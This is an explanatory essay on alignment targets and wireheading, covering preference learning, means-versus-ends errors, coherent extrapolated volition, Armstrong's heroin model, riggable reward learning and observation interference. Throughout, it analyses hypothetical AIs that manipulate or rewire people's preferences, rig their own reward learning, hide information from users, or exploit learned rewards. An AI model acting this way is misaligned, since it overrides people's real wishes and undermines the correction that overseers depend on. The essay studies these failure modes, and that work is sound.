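*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that the field mostly treats human values as preferences, sometimes calling them reward or utility. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, argues that people value things in several ways and that designers must choose which of these an AI should learn. It could learn people's dispositions to choose, which is how Butlin reads Russell, or their desires and their beliefs about what is good. It could also learn the values their brains assign to actions and outcomes, or the brain's own reward function.

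Butlin describes this last option as an innate disposition to treat some things as rewarding, from which people learn to value everything else. It differs from the reward function that inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's choices. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are probably innate rewards, while people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

Butlin tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. The brain's reward function does fairly well at first. A high-reward life would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real relationships, friends and family. Some psychologists also think learning is rewarding in itself, in which case such a life would include knowledge and new abilities.

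But the brain produces these rewards itself, in response to sights, sounds and tastes. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, views the part of us that learns from reward as a smaller agent inside the mind, and the rest of the brain as part of that agent's environment. On this view, stimulating the right place in the brain would give the agent a high reward without any food or friends. An AI that learned this function perfectly and maximized it might still choose to wirehead people.

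The conclusion depends on what counts as the reward. A life in the experience machine would score very highly if pleasure itself is the reward, but not necessarily if pleasure only signals that a reward has arrived, because the machine could produce the signal without the reward. Butlin adds that people may have several reward functions, or none, since the brain seems to use more than one system to learn what is valuable. His argument is a reason to prefer a target such as people's considered desires, which can include a desire not to live on stimulation.

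### When a learner mistakes means for ends

People choose many things only for what they lead to, which also makes it hard for an AI to learn what they value from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her AI should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

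Common methods of learning from comparisons cannot easily distinguish these cases. They show someone two short sequences of events and assume that she prefers the one with more reward. But she may also consider where each sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if she does, and every sequence is a single step, the learned reward matches the value of each state even with unlimited data. A state's value is the reward she expects to follow from it. The standard method would therefore treat an unpleasant step towards a great benefit as a great benefit in itself. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

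Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. In the main example, an AI moves between an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 and a goal worth a large number M. From the ordinary state, each attempt to reach the means succeeds with a small probability ε. The AI can then stay at the means for any length of time or go on to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An AI that keeps heading for the goal spends about 100 steps in the ordinary state, one at the means and one at the goal. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it scores the means at 5 instead of −1.

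| What the AI does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps heading for the goal | (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97 | (100 + 5)/102 ≈ 1.03 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 |

The AI stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the person. The learned reward is still much higher for the goal than for the means, but the AI can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps, while it can collect the smaller reward at every step.

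Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer, until the patient no longer needs therapy. An AI that had learned to value each short success might keep asking patients to resist for one minute and never cure them.

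Their strongest theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they leave the question of how often real situations resemble it for future work. They expect trouble where people can reach their goals only rarely but an AI can repeat the means indefinitely.

Leila's life may fit that description. She reads the school's messages to find out whether her son needs her, and an AI that assigned reward to the messages themselves could have them sent all day. Good feelings can also be means, as when she rests to have the energy to look after him. Her son will grow up only once, but an electrode could keep her feeling rested indefinitely, so an AI that gave that feeling even a small reward of its own might prefer the electrode. Mistaking means for ends could also make an AI overvalue things that bring no pleasure, such as Alice's vegetables.

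## How would a learner judge an option nobody has faced, such as safe permanent bliss?

Leila has never accepted or refused anything like an electrode that would keep her feeling rested for life, and nobody has been offered a device that gives safe, permanent bliss. The drugs people have turned down all had drawbacks, such as addiction, illness, expense or shame, so their refusals don't show whether they objected to the pleasure or to the drawbacks. A learner that had watched all those refusals would still have to extrapolate from them to an option without those drawbacks.

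### Two reward functions that agree about the past

Suppose a learner describes each of Maria's options by its pleasure, its harm, and how much of the pleasure comes from acting directly on her brain ("direct pleasure"). In every option she has faced so far, the harm has been exactly twice the direct pleasure. One reward function subtracts the harm from the pleasure, while another ignores harm and subtracts twice the direct pleasure instead.

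| Option | Pleasure | Direct pleasure | Harm | Pleasure minus harm | Pleasure minus twice direct pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Evening at home | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Getting drunk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Heroin | 10 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Safe permanent bliss | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The two functions give the same scores to everything Maria has faced, so, as with Tom's drug use, seeing more of the same behaviour would not help the learner choose between them. But one ranks permanent bliss first and the other ranks it last, so the learner's judgement of bliss depends entirely on its prior. If it began with a probability of 0.6 for the function that subtracts harm, bliss has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If it began with 0.4, the value is −20.

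Coffee acts directly on the brain and does most people little harm, and they drink it happily, which suggests that they don't mind direct pleasure as such. But coffee leaves the rest of the day much as it was. Maria might object to direct pleasure only when it replaces everything else. A function that represented this objection would fit both her coffee drinking and her refusal of heroin, and it would also rank permanent bliss last.

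### Extending the function, or asking

A learner could judge the new option with whichever function it has already fitted, as machine-learning systems do by default. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go badly wrong. A system can learn a goal that works well in training, then competently pursue it in new situations with bad results, even when the designers specified the right goal.

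*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The program would be useless for patients who had not yet been treated. A learner could confuse harm with direct pleasure in the same way. If its designers had given it no way to represent where pleasure comes from, it could not consider the function that ranks bliss last.

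The learner could instead ask people now what they think of permanent bliss. In the experience-machine surveys, many said they would refuse something like it, though their answers varied with the wording. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* counts only current preferences, since someone wireheaded by force might then want very strongly for it to continue. But Maria might refuse only because she wrongly thinks the bliss would fade after a week, and an AI that took her at her word would then be acting on her mistake.

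### What Maria would want if she knew more

Idealized preferences are what a person would want if they were better informed and could reflect more fully. They are supposed to remove such errors. The best-known plan for building an AI around them is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's "volition" is for box B.

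The AI would work out how people's wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also model them growing up together, because people develop their views around others. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, the idea would horrify him, so his volition doesn't include the murder. Tom's volition might exclude his craving for his drug in the same way.

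"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, supposes that almost everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings. If extrapolated people disagreed about bliss, the AI would presumably take no action on bliss either.

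Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- Spread: the result is unpredictable, for example because Maria might come to want bliss or might not, depending on chance.
- Muddle: her wishes contradict each other, as when she would want bliss if she didn't have it and want it to stop if she did.
- Distance: her present self would find the result hard to understand, even after someone explained it.

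All three should weaken "do this" much more than they weaken "don't do that". Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can grasp. That is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, though perhaps a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. By the same rule, an AI would not give Maria an electrode just because some remote version of her approved of it. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI consults a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing.

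This is quite strong protection against wireheading, but it may not last. In the same document, Yudkowsky moves the rules about caution and agreement out of the core of the design, because rules fixed at the start might be too hard to change later. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could then rewrite them.

A reader of one of Sotala's essays also objected that who someone would be if she were smarter depends heavily on the order in which she learned things. Maria might see permanent bliss as a cure if she first read a hundred accounts of depression, but as a trap if she first read a hundred accounts of recovery from addiction. Another reader was less worried, since the aim was to reach somewhere "nice and tolerable" rather than one perfect answer. That helps if every order of learning leads somewhere tolerable, but in this example Maria could end up either accepting permanent bliss or refusing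 it.

Arbital discusses how to help someone with incoherent preferences, such as a man who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to measure how much he would enjoy each pizza and give him the one he would enjoy most. This is sensible for pizza, but if Maria's wishes about bliss were equally confused, the same rule would give her the electrode. Arbital's other suggestions, such as letting him choose his own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned, don't carry this risk. Arbital also says that giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to him is unhelpful.

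### Does knowing how it feels inform a preference or replace it?

In January 2010, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated whether a friendly AI would wirehead people. Wei Dai suggested that such an AI might find that people would choose wireheading if they knew how it felt. Kaj Sotala replied in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010).

Sotala initially took Dai to mean that people would want wireheading once they had it. He replied, convincingly, that wanting and liking are separate, so engineers could build a device that people enjoyed throughout but still wanted to stop, or one that left them indifferent to whether it continued. Whether Maria would want more therefore depends on how the device works, and is little evidence of whether her earlier refusal was wrong.

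He also imagined an "anti-wirehead", someone rewired to feel terrible pain and to seek more of it. The victim would resist rescue, but hardly anyone would conclude that he had been wrong to not want the pain before. If people's desire for bliss after rewiring proved that they had been wrong to refuse it, the victim's desire for pain would prove that he had been wrong too.

Dai pointed out that the essay had misread his argument, and Sotala corrected it. The AI in Dai's argument would work out what people would want now if they had one more piece of information, rather than install the device and see what they want afterwards. Dai thought it acceptable for a person's wants to change through new evidence, through working out the consequences of existing beliefs, or through correcting an old error in reasoning. He thought changes caused by new errors or accidental brain damage were unacceptable,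 and that forgetting and deliberate modification depended on the case. Learning how bliss feels would count as new evidence, while anti-wireheading would be closer to brain damage.

Sotala answered that "knowing how it feels" could mean either knowing in the abstract that bliss would be the best feeling possible or remembering the experience. Maria already has the abstract knowledge and still refuses. Remembering happiness doesn't make someone as happy as they were at the time, and Sotala argued that a memory with no emotional pull would leave Maria's preferences unchanged.

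Dai then offered an example in which you prefer a red flavour of ice cream to a blue one because you like red, though you have tasted neither. An AI predicts that you would choose blue if you knew the tastes, and Dai suggested that you would surely switch. Sotala agreed that he would, because he wanted the better taste all along. But he argued that someone who wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue would not switch, and that someone might likewise want the best life whose enjoyment doesn't come from wireheading. He conceded that learning exactly how much better bliss was might persuade a few people.

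The title of Sotala's essay claims too much, at least as people ordinarily talk about wanting. One reader described refusing sushi, being persuaded to try it, and then eating it all the time. It seems natural to say that he had been mistaken. Another reader explained that wireheading might be different, because the first reader had wrongly expected to dislike sushi, while someone who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely.

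This suggests that new knowledge informs a preference if it corrects a belief that the preference depended on. If Maria refuses bliss because she expects it to feel hollow, learning that it doesn't should change her mind, and an AI that took this into account would serve her better. If she refuses because she wants to be there for her friends, knowing how bliss feels has no bearing on her reason. If the knowledge changes her mind anyway, it has probably given her a new desire.

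The test is hard to apply to a vivid memory. If the AI models Maria with a memory of bliss that doesn't make her want it again, she may not really know what bliss is like. If the memory does make her want it, that desire might come from knowing how good it was, or it might be a craving like Tom's. The AI would need to work out which it was from a model of her brain before it could say what she would want if informed.

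The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to think some choices don't allow this separation. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach people something they could learn in no other way and also change what they care about. In her best-known example, someone can become a vampire. Friends who have already done it recommend it warmly, but they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice by imagining how each option would feel and comparing them. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

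Permanent bliss would probably be such an experience. If a thousand people had tried it, Maria could learn how highly they rated it, but the ratings would come from people the bliss had already changed. Wanting to find out what an experience is like is a more plausible reason to become a parent, or even a vampire, than to accept a state in which she might never reflect on anything again. On Paul's account, there may be no settled answer to what Maria would prefer if she knew how bliss felt but was otherwise the same person. An AI that reported an answer would have chosen between her preferences before the bliss and her preferences after it, perhaps without its designers noticing.

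### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann how little behaviour alone reveals about preferences, instead wants an AI to notice when the concepts behind its goal stop fitting the world. Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues use the definition of death as an example. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went with permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI still using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for causing several deaths.

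Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The concept of a good life may be about to splinter, as the concept of death did, because feeling good has so far come mostly with friends, health and things worth doing, and a safe electrode would provide the feeling without them.

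In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong describes a test in which an AI learns from pictures where every smiling person has "happy" written across the image and every unsmiling person has "sad". It then meets pictures where face and word disagree. It should notice the mismatch and produce several candidate goals, such as one based on faces and another based on words. The new pictures need no labels, because the AI can learn from them which features can vary separately. People can then choose between the candidates. In Maria's case, a description of safe bliss would replace the new pictures, and the AI would present both columns of the table to her instead of silently choosing one.

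There is some evidence that AI can correctly apply a learned goal to unfamiliar situations. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and when researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), however, report in *CoinRun* that their agent extended the goal correctly with no new reward information. That result could be checked because everyone agreed that the goal was to get the coin. Nobody can check an extrapolation about bliss this way, because people disagree about the right answer.

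A concept can also be extended in more than one legitimate way. Armstrong's example is temperature, which split into a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Physicists didn't need to decide which was the real one, but an AI deciding whether to use an electrode has to act on some version of "a good life". Armstrong accepts that judging whether a concept has been extended well depends on values that must themselves be extended.

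When several candidates remain, Armstrong suggests mixing them so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. If one candidate is based on art and another on human lives, mixing them avoids any future that lacks either one. Filan objected that two candidates might be exact opposites in the new situation, and Armstrong conceded that mixing doesn't really work in that case.

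The two functions in the table are opposites of this kind. Suppose Maria spends a share b of her remaining life in bliss, and one function scores her life at 100 + 100b and the other at 100 − 100b. The sum of the logarithms is highest at b = 0, so she gets no bliss. But a reward function has no natural zero, so adding 100 to every score in the second function doesn't change how it ranks the options. That function then gives 200 − 100b, and the sum is highest at b = 0.5. The AI would put her in bliss for half her life because of an arbitrary choice of zero. Taking the lower of the two scores, which a reader of Sotala's essay proposed for a similar problem, has the same weakness.

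Armstrong also replied to Filan that an AI can ignore a possible reversal in someone's preferences if there is no hint of it in their behaviour. If Filan has always wanted more money in his bank account, an AI needn't worry that he will want less of it once some unrelated number passes a threshold. This reply works for bank accounts, but it doesn't rule out the function that ranks bliss last, because many people have said they would refuse a life of artificial pleasure.

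### Leaving the option to people

A more cautious AI would not act on such options until the people concerned had decided. One of Sotala's readers defended a strict version of this rule, under which rewiring a person's brain is acceptable only with that person's prior informed consent. He would not forcibly wirehead anyone or forcibly disconnect someone who had chosen it.

How much this rule harms people depends on what they want. Suppose bliss might be worth 100 points to Maria, accumulating evenly over fifty years. If she would be right to accept, she loses 2 points for each year of waiting. At a probability of 0.6 that she would be right, giving her bliss now is worth 20, while waiting t years for an accurate answer is worth 0.6 × (100 − 2t), or 60 − 1.2t. An AI that maximized expected value should therefore be willing to wait up to about 33 years. At a probability of 0.9, acting now is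 worth 80, and the AI should wait less than six years. A fixed rule would make it wait however confident it became. This would help Maria most if the AI were confident but mistaken, though she would lose the most if its confidence were justified.

If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent to permanent bliss before trying it. Sotala noted that present consent is an obvious test of which changes to a mind are acceptable, but that it too has pitfalls. His anti-wirehead would refuse to be cured, so a rule requiring present consent would leave the anti-wirehead in pain unless it gave priority to what he wanted before anyone altered him.

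### If informed people would choose bliss

Suppose none of these problems arises. The AI has modelled people correctly, and they understand what they would gain and lose. Their reasons don't depend on a false belief or a craving, and they reach the same conclusion whatever order they learn things in. If they choose permanent bliss, an AI that inferred this would have made no mistake, and by the standard of preference learning it would be right to give them that bliss. They might choose it because the hedonism hypothesis is true of them, or because they value other things as well but judge that enough bliss is worth more.

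Someone who treats a choice of bliss as proof that the chooser was badly informed has decided the answer in advance and stopped using preferences as the standard. So has a hedonist who treats every refusal as proof of ignorance. In a comment on *Why No Wireheading?*, a reader admits that he can't explain to the essay's author why wireheading doesn't count as a win for him, any more than the author can explain to him why it does.

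People could still call a world of contented wireheads a failure, but only by another standard. One respectable view in philosophy is that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not anyone wants them. To act on this view, designers would have to put those goods into the AI's objective and keep them there against the considered wishes of the people it served. They would again be choosing a fixed goal, which is hard to write down correctly.

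Arbital discusses a similar temptation. If the ancient Greeks had built an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, they might have looked at the result before running it and been horrified that it contained no glorious deaths in battle. If they had overruled it, they would have imposed their own values on everyone after them. But if they had run it without looking, a flaw in the design might have turned their world into paperclips. One compromise is to let a single person inspect the result and say only "proceed" or "stop".

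An inspector who saw a future of permanent bliss would probably stop it. She would have good reason to doubt the extrapolation, because a flawed AI would be quite likely to produce this result, as earlier sections explain, and she could not easily tell a flawed AI from a correct one. If she stopped it without such doubts, she would be overruling what people wanted.

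## Can an AI that treats preferences as fixed still end up changing them?

People might also choose permanent bliss because an AI had first changed what they want. Russell concedes in *If We Succeed* that a machine might subtly influence a person's surroundings to "gradually mold" her preferences until they were easier to satisfy, much as propaganda fits people's wishes to the existing structures of power. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* includes among the open problems of his approach how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people in this way.

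Designers can't solve the problem by treating every change in preferences as damage. A newborn baby has almost none of the preferences she will have as an adult, and Russell thinks people acquire many of theirs by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting the preferences that would explain the behaviour of those around them. An AI that served one person from 2022 to 2035, while her preferences changed, would have to choose whether to follow her earlier preferences, her later ones or some average of the two.

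An AI can change a person's preferences even if its model treats them as fixed. Heroin, for example, changes what people want whether or not the model allows for it. The assistance game seems to avoid this problem because the human in it has the same preferences from start to finish. An AI that believes it is in such a game treats those preferences as a fact to discover, like a date of birth, so it should see no point in trying to alter them. (The next section considers models in which preferences change.)

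### Armstrong's heroin model

Stuart Armstrong claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) that an AI that treats preferences as fixed could still manipulate people, by forcing them to confirm, in words or actions, that they had preferences it could easily satisfy.

A reader called jessicata replied with an example in which this doesn't happen. An AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a woman likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so the expected value of giving it to her is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The AI also believes that she will report her tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, with or without the drug. It therefore expects to learn just as much without giving her heroin, so it leaves her alone. The AI is wrong about how heroin would affect her answer, but this error protects her because the AI doesn't see the drug as a way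 to make her approve.

Armstrong answered that his AI could predict the drug's effect in advance. He worked out what would follow from this in *Heroin model*, where the AI's only decision is whether to force heroin on someone. The person could then strongly seek heroin, seek it, neither seek nor avoid it, avoid it or strongly avoid it. These responses hardly matter except as evidence of what he wants. He will in fact desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on him and moderately avoid it if the AI does not.

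The AI assumes that people are rational, so that what they do always matches what they want. It considers five simple preferences, ranging from strongly wanting heroin to strongly wanting to avoid it. It also considers twenty compound preferences, which depend on what the AI does. Four of the 25 are enough to show how the model works:

| What the person wants | Behaviour after forced heroin | Behaviour otherwise | Value of forcing | Value of not forcing |
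|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants to avoid heroin | Avoids strongly | Avoids strongly | −2 | 2 |
| Wants to avoid heroin | Avoids | Avoids | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly wants heroin | Seeks strongly | Seeks strongly | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on him, otherwise wants to avoid it | Seeks strongly | Avoids | 2 | 1 |

At first the AI gives a probability of 0.45 to each of the first two rows. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to the third row, forcing the drug on him would be worth 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, while not forcing it would be worth +1.15, so the AI doesn't force it.

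Now suppose the AI learns exactly how people react to heroin before it decides. No simple preference would make the same man seek the drug desperately in one case and avoid it in the other. Only the compound preference in the last row fits, so the AI becomes certain of it. Forcing heroin on him is then worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the AI forces it.

The fault is in the AI's model of humans. Heroin makes the man seek more of it, whatever he wanted before. An AI that knew this would ignore his craving and infer his wishes from how he behaves without the drug. But Armstrong's AI can't discover its mistake by watching people, because some compound preference will fit anything they do, as his later theorem with Mindermann on irrational agents would suggest. Better predictions made the AI more dangerous. According to its model, it has served a preference the man always had, but anyone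 who understands addiction would say it gave him a new one.

Armstrong described a cruder case in his exchange with readers of his earlier post. If someone points a gun at a woman and orders her to say she is perfectly happy, a sensible observer will assume she is lying. An AI that treated her as rational and truthful would conclude that she likes being threatened this way.

Armstrong argued that telling the AI manipulation is bad would not stop it, because according to its own model it is not manipulating anyone. Designers can't rule out compound preferences either, since people have them. One reader of *Heroin model* pointed out that someone given a single sock will look for a second only because he has the first, and few people would object to the gift. Another reader imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. A person could rationally refuse the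 first dose and then beg for the second.

### What behaviour can't reveal

The withdrawal drug also shows a weakness in the heroin model. Someone who has taken the drug seeks each dose desperately, yet he would have been better off never starting. The strength of his craving is weak evidence of whether life is better or worse on the drug than without it.

A commenter on *Heroin model* turned this kind of doubt into a general objection. The man in the model never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on him. His behaviour shows what he wants with or without the injection, but not which of the two situations he prefers. Subtracting 1,000 points from every outcome after the injection would therefore leave all the AI's predictions unchanged, but it would change the AI's decision, because forcing heroin would then be worth −998 instead of 2.

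The AI's choice depends on its prior. If it gives probability q to the version with 1,000 points subtracted, and the rest to Armstrong's version, forcing heroin is worth 2 − 1,000q. This exceeds the 1 point for not forcing it only if q is below one in a thousand, so even a small q would be enough to protect the man. But if the AI also considered a version with 1,000 points added, and that version were as likely as the one with 1,000 subtracted, the two would cancel and the AI would force the drug again, by 2 points to 1.

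The commenter proposed a way to get the missing comparison. Suppose some event always accompanies the drug, such as a van arriving at the door. Assuming the man is rational, he will try to make the van come if he would be better off in the future that begins with it, and he will bolt the door if he would be worse off. If he does neither, the AI should score the two futures about equally, so it has no incentive to send the van.

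Armstrong accepted part of this. He pointed out that comparing any two utility functions requires a common scale, and thought a method for finding one might also work for the two halves of a compound preference. But once the AI has a scale, he said, it will pick whichever half is easier to satisfy, and the commenter agreed. Armstrong also explained that his numbers came from first imagining an AI that estimates the size of a reward from how hard someone works to get more of it, so desperate seeking counted as a sign of great reward. The commenter asked why desperate seeking wasn't a sign of how bad it is to go without, and Armstrong conceded this was a good point.

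Armstrong and the commenter never agreed on whether the AI was making the man's preferences "easier to satisfy". The commenter argued that an addict might demand twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, and that an AI looking for easy preferences would instead make people want something already true, such as the speed of light being above 100 metres per second. Armstrong replied that heroin was only the first step towards wireheading. Once someone was addicted, the AI could offer her another dose for confirming that her true reward function was r, where r was any function the AI chose. The AI would believe her because it would assume that a rational person wouldn't misstate everything she wants for one dose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a flaw, probably the same one as before, and the exchange ended there.

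The objection defeats the claim that an AI of this kind will force heroin on people whatever its prior, but not the more modest claim that it could do so under some priors. The modest claim matters because some researchers had thought the idea incoherent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote under Armstrong's earlier post that he could not construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates people in this way. He argued that if the agent recognizes that its own action would cause someone's approval, it won't count the approval as evidence, and if it doesn't recognize this, it has no reason to take the action. The heroin model describes a third possibility, in which the AI foresees the approval and explains it as something the person wanted all along, on condition that the AI acted. Treating preferences as fixed does not exclude this, because a fixed preference can include conditions about what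 the AI does.

The model also leaves out the step on which Russell's case depends, because the man acts only after the AI has decided. If the AI asks Maria beforehand whether she wants a pleasure implant, she compares a future with it to one without it. The AI can learn from her refusal which future she prefers, but it can't learn this from her later behaviour. Asking her doesn't solve the problem if the AI has become too confident to ask, or dismisses her refusal as a mistake. The commenter's repair has a similar gap. If Maria is asleep, or has no idea that an implant is possible, she won't bolt the door, and the AI would conclude that she doesn't mind either way. It would then have no reason to operate for her sake, but any small benefit elsewhere could lead it to operate anyway.

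### Rigging the answer

An AI may have a simpler way to influence what it learns if its designers define the right answer as whatever someone later says or does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of when this is possible. "Online" means that the AI learns its reward function while also acting to maximize it.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so it is worth 10 to a child whose goal is to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child whose goal is to be a doctor. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". She can then choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask, so she asks her mother and gets 10.

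Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father is still worth 1, so the child still asks her mother. To steer the answer, she accepts a certain loss of 1 under either goal. As a banker she gets 9 instead of 10, and as a doctor she would get 0 instead of 1.

A process that allows this is riggable. More exactly, let h be a complete history of what the AI did and saw, let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history, and let π be the AI's policy. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

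Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy, and if this remains true from every point partway through. The AI's actions may then settle which reward function it ends up with, but they can't push the result in a chosen direction on average.

An AI can still have a reason to interfere with an unriggable learning process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and the AI earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it earn the point if the other side wins instead. The probability that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

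The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. Here the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, written μ, and the AI's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If the child knows that her parents agree but not what they think, she can learn which world she lives in by asking either one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, they prove that, given a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one.

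The test used a small simulated grid, with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The agent lost 0.1 points with each move. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked to her to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Because it had asked neither parent, it still gave each career a 50% chance of being right, so it took the money and counted its score as 4.9. Its score was −0.1 when judged by the "doctor" answer it had avoided hearing.

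Suppose engineers tell an AI to serve whatever Maria says she wants on Monday. If the AI does nothing, she will refuse an implant and the AI will score 0. If it operates on her on Sunday, she will wake up wanting the implant and say so, and the AI will score 10. The AI couldn't raise its score this way if it were told to serve whatever she wanted last Friday, because it can't change what she wanted in the past.

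Armstrong and colleagues show that a similar change can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI maximizes the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own message in the envelope. If it instead maximizes the reward that person would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing this, because its own message isn't evidence of what the person would have written. In the grid, agents built on this principle took the mother's answer as the standard and went straight to the money or the stethoscope when they already knew what she would say.

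A fully uninfluenceable design would give up some of people's ability to correct an AI after its release, which is one of their main safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to get a great deal right beforehand.

Such a design would not necessarily prevent wireheading, either. The AI in the heroin model is uninfluenceable by this definition. It treats the man's preference as a fact about the world and updates its beliefs correctly on what it learns. The problem is in P(R | μ), the rule linking facts about a person to preferences, and therefore in the human model. If that rule counts "craves heroin after the injection" as part of what he has always wanted, the AI can reach the wrong answer without rigging the learning process.

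### Controlling what people see

An AI can also change what people choose without changing what they want, by controlling what they know. So Maria's refusal protects her only if she understands what the AI is proposing.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which the human and the AI each see only part of the world. An action interferes with observations if it gives the human strictly less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. Since both players have the same goal, one might expect a perfect assistant never to interfere.

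An AI that treats preferences as fixed can sometimes still end up changing them. In one example, an AI installs software with a 50 per cent chance of success. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, she can't tell whether it worked, and running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. The AI therefore switches on the error messages, which let her run the experiment only when it will work, raising the average value to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to interfere if it sees nothing the human can't see and she plays as well as possible.

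They found three situations in which the best assistant does interfere. In the first, it knows something that the human doesn't. For example, a woman asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the AI can tell which ones will work with her other software. If it has no way to tell her, it does best to hide the versions that won't work, so that she chooses one that will. If it can send her a message explaining the problem, it no longer needs to hide anything, though messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

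In the second, more troubling situation, a woman is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The AI will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can make one of the two ordinary computers look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. The AI learns what it needs for the later choice, at little loss to her now, because she has only a weak preference between the two machines on offer. It has no incentive to do this if she can state her preference, but in the example she acts only on her immediate choice.

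In the third case, the human makes mistakes. She has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a long manual also gives its value. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person with the summary chooses between 0 and an average of 4, and picks correctly about 98 per cent of the time. With the manual, she almost always picks correctly when the difference is 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is 1. Her expected payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual, so the AI gives her the summary.

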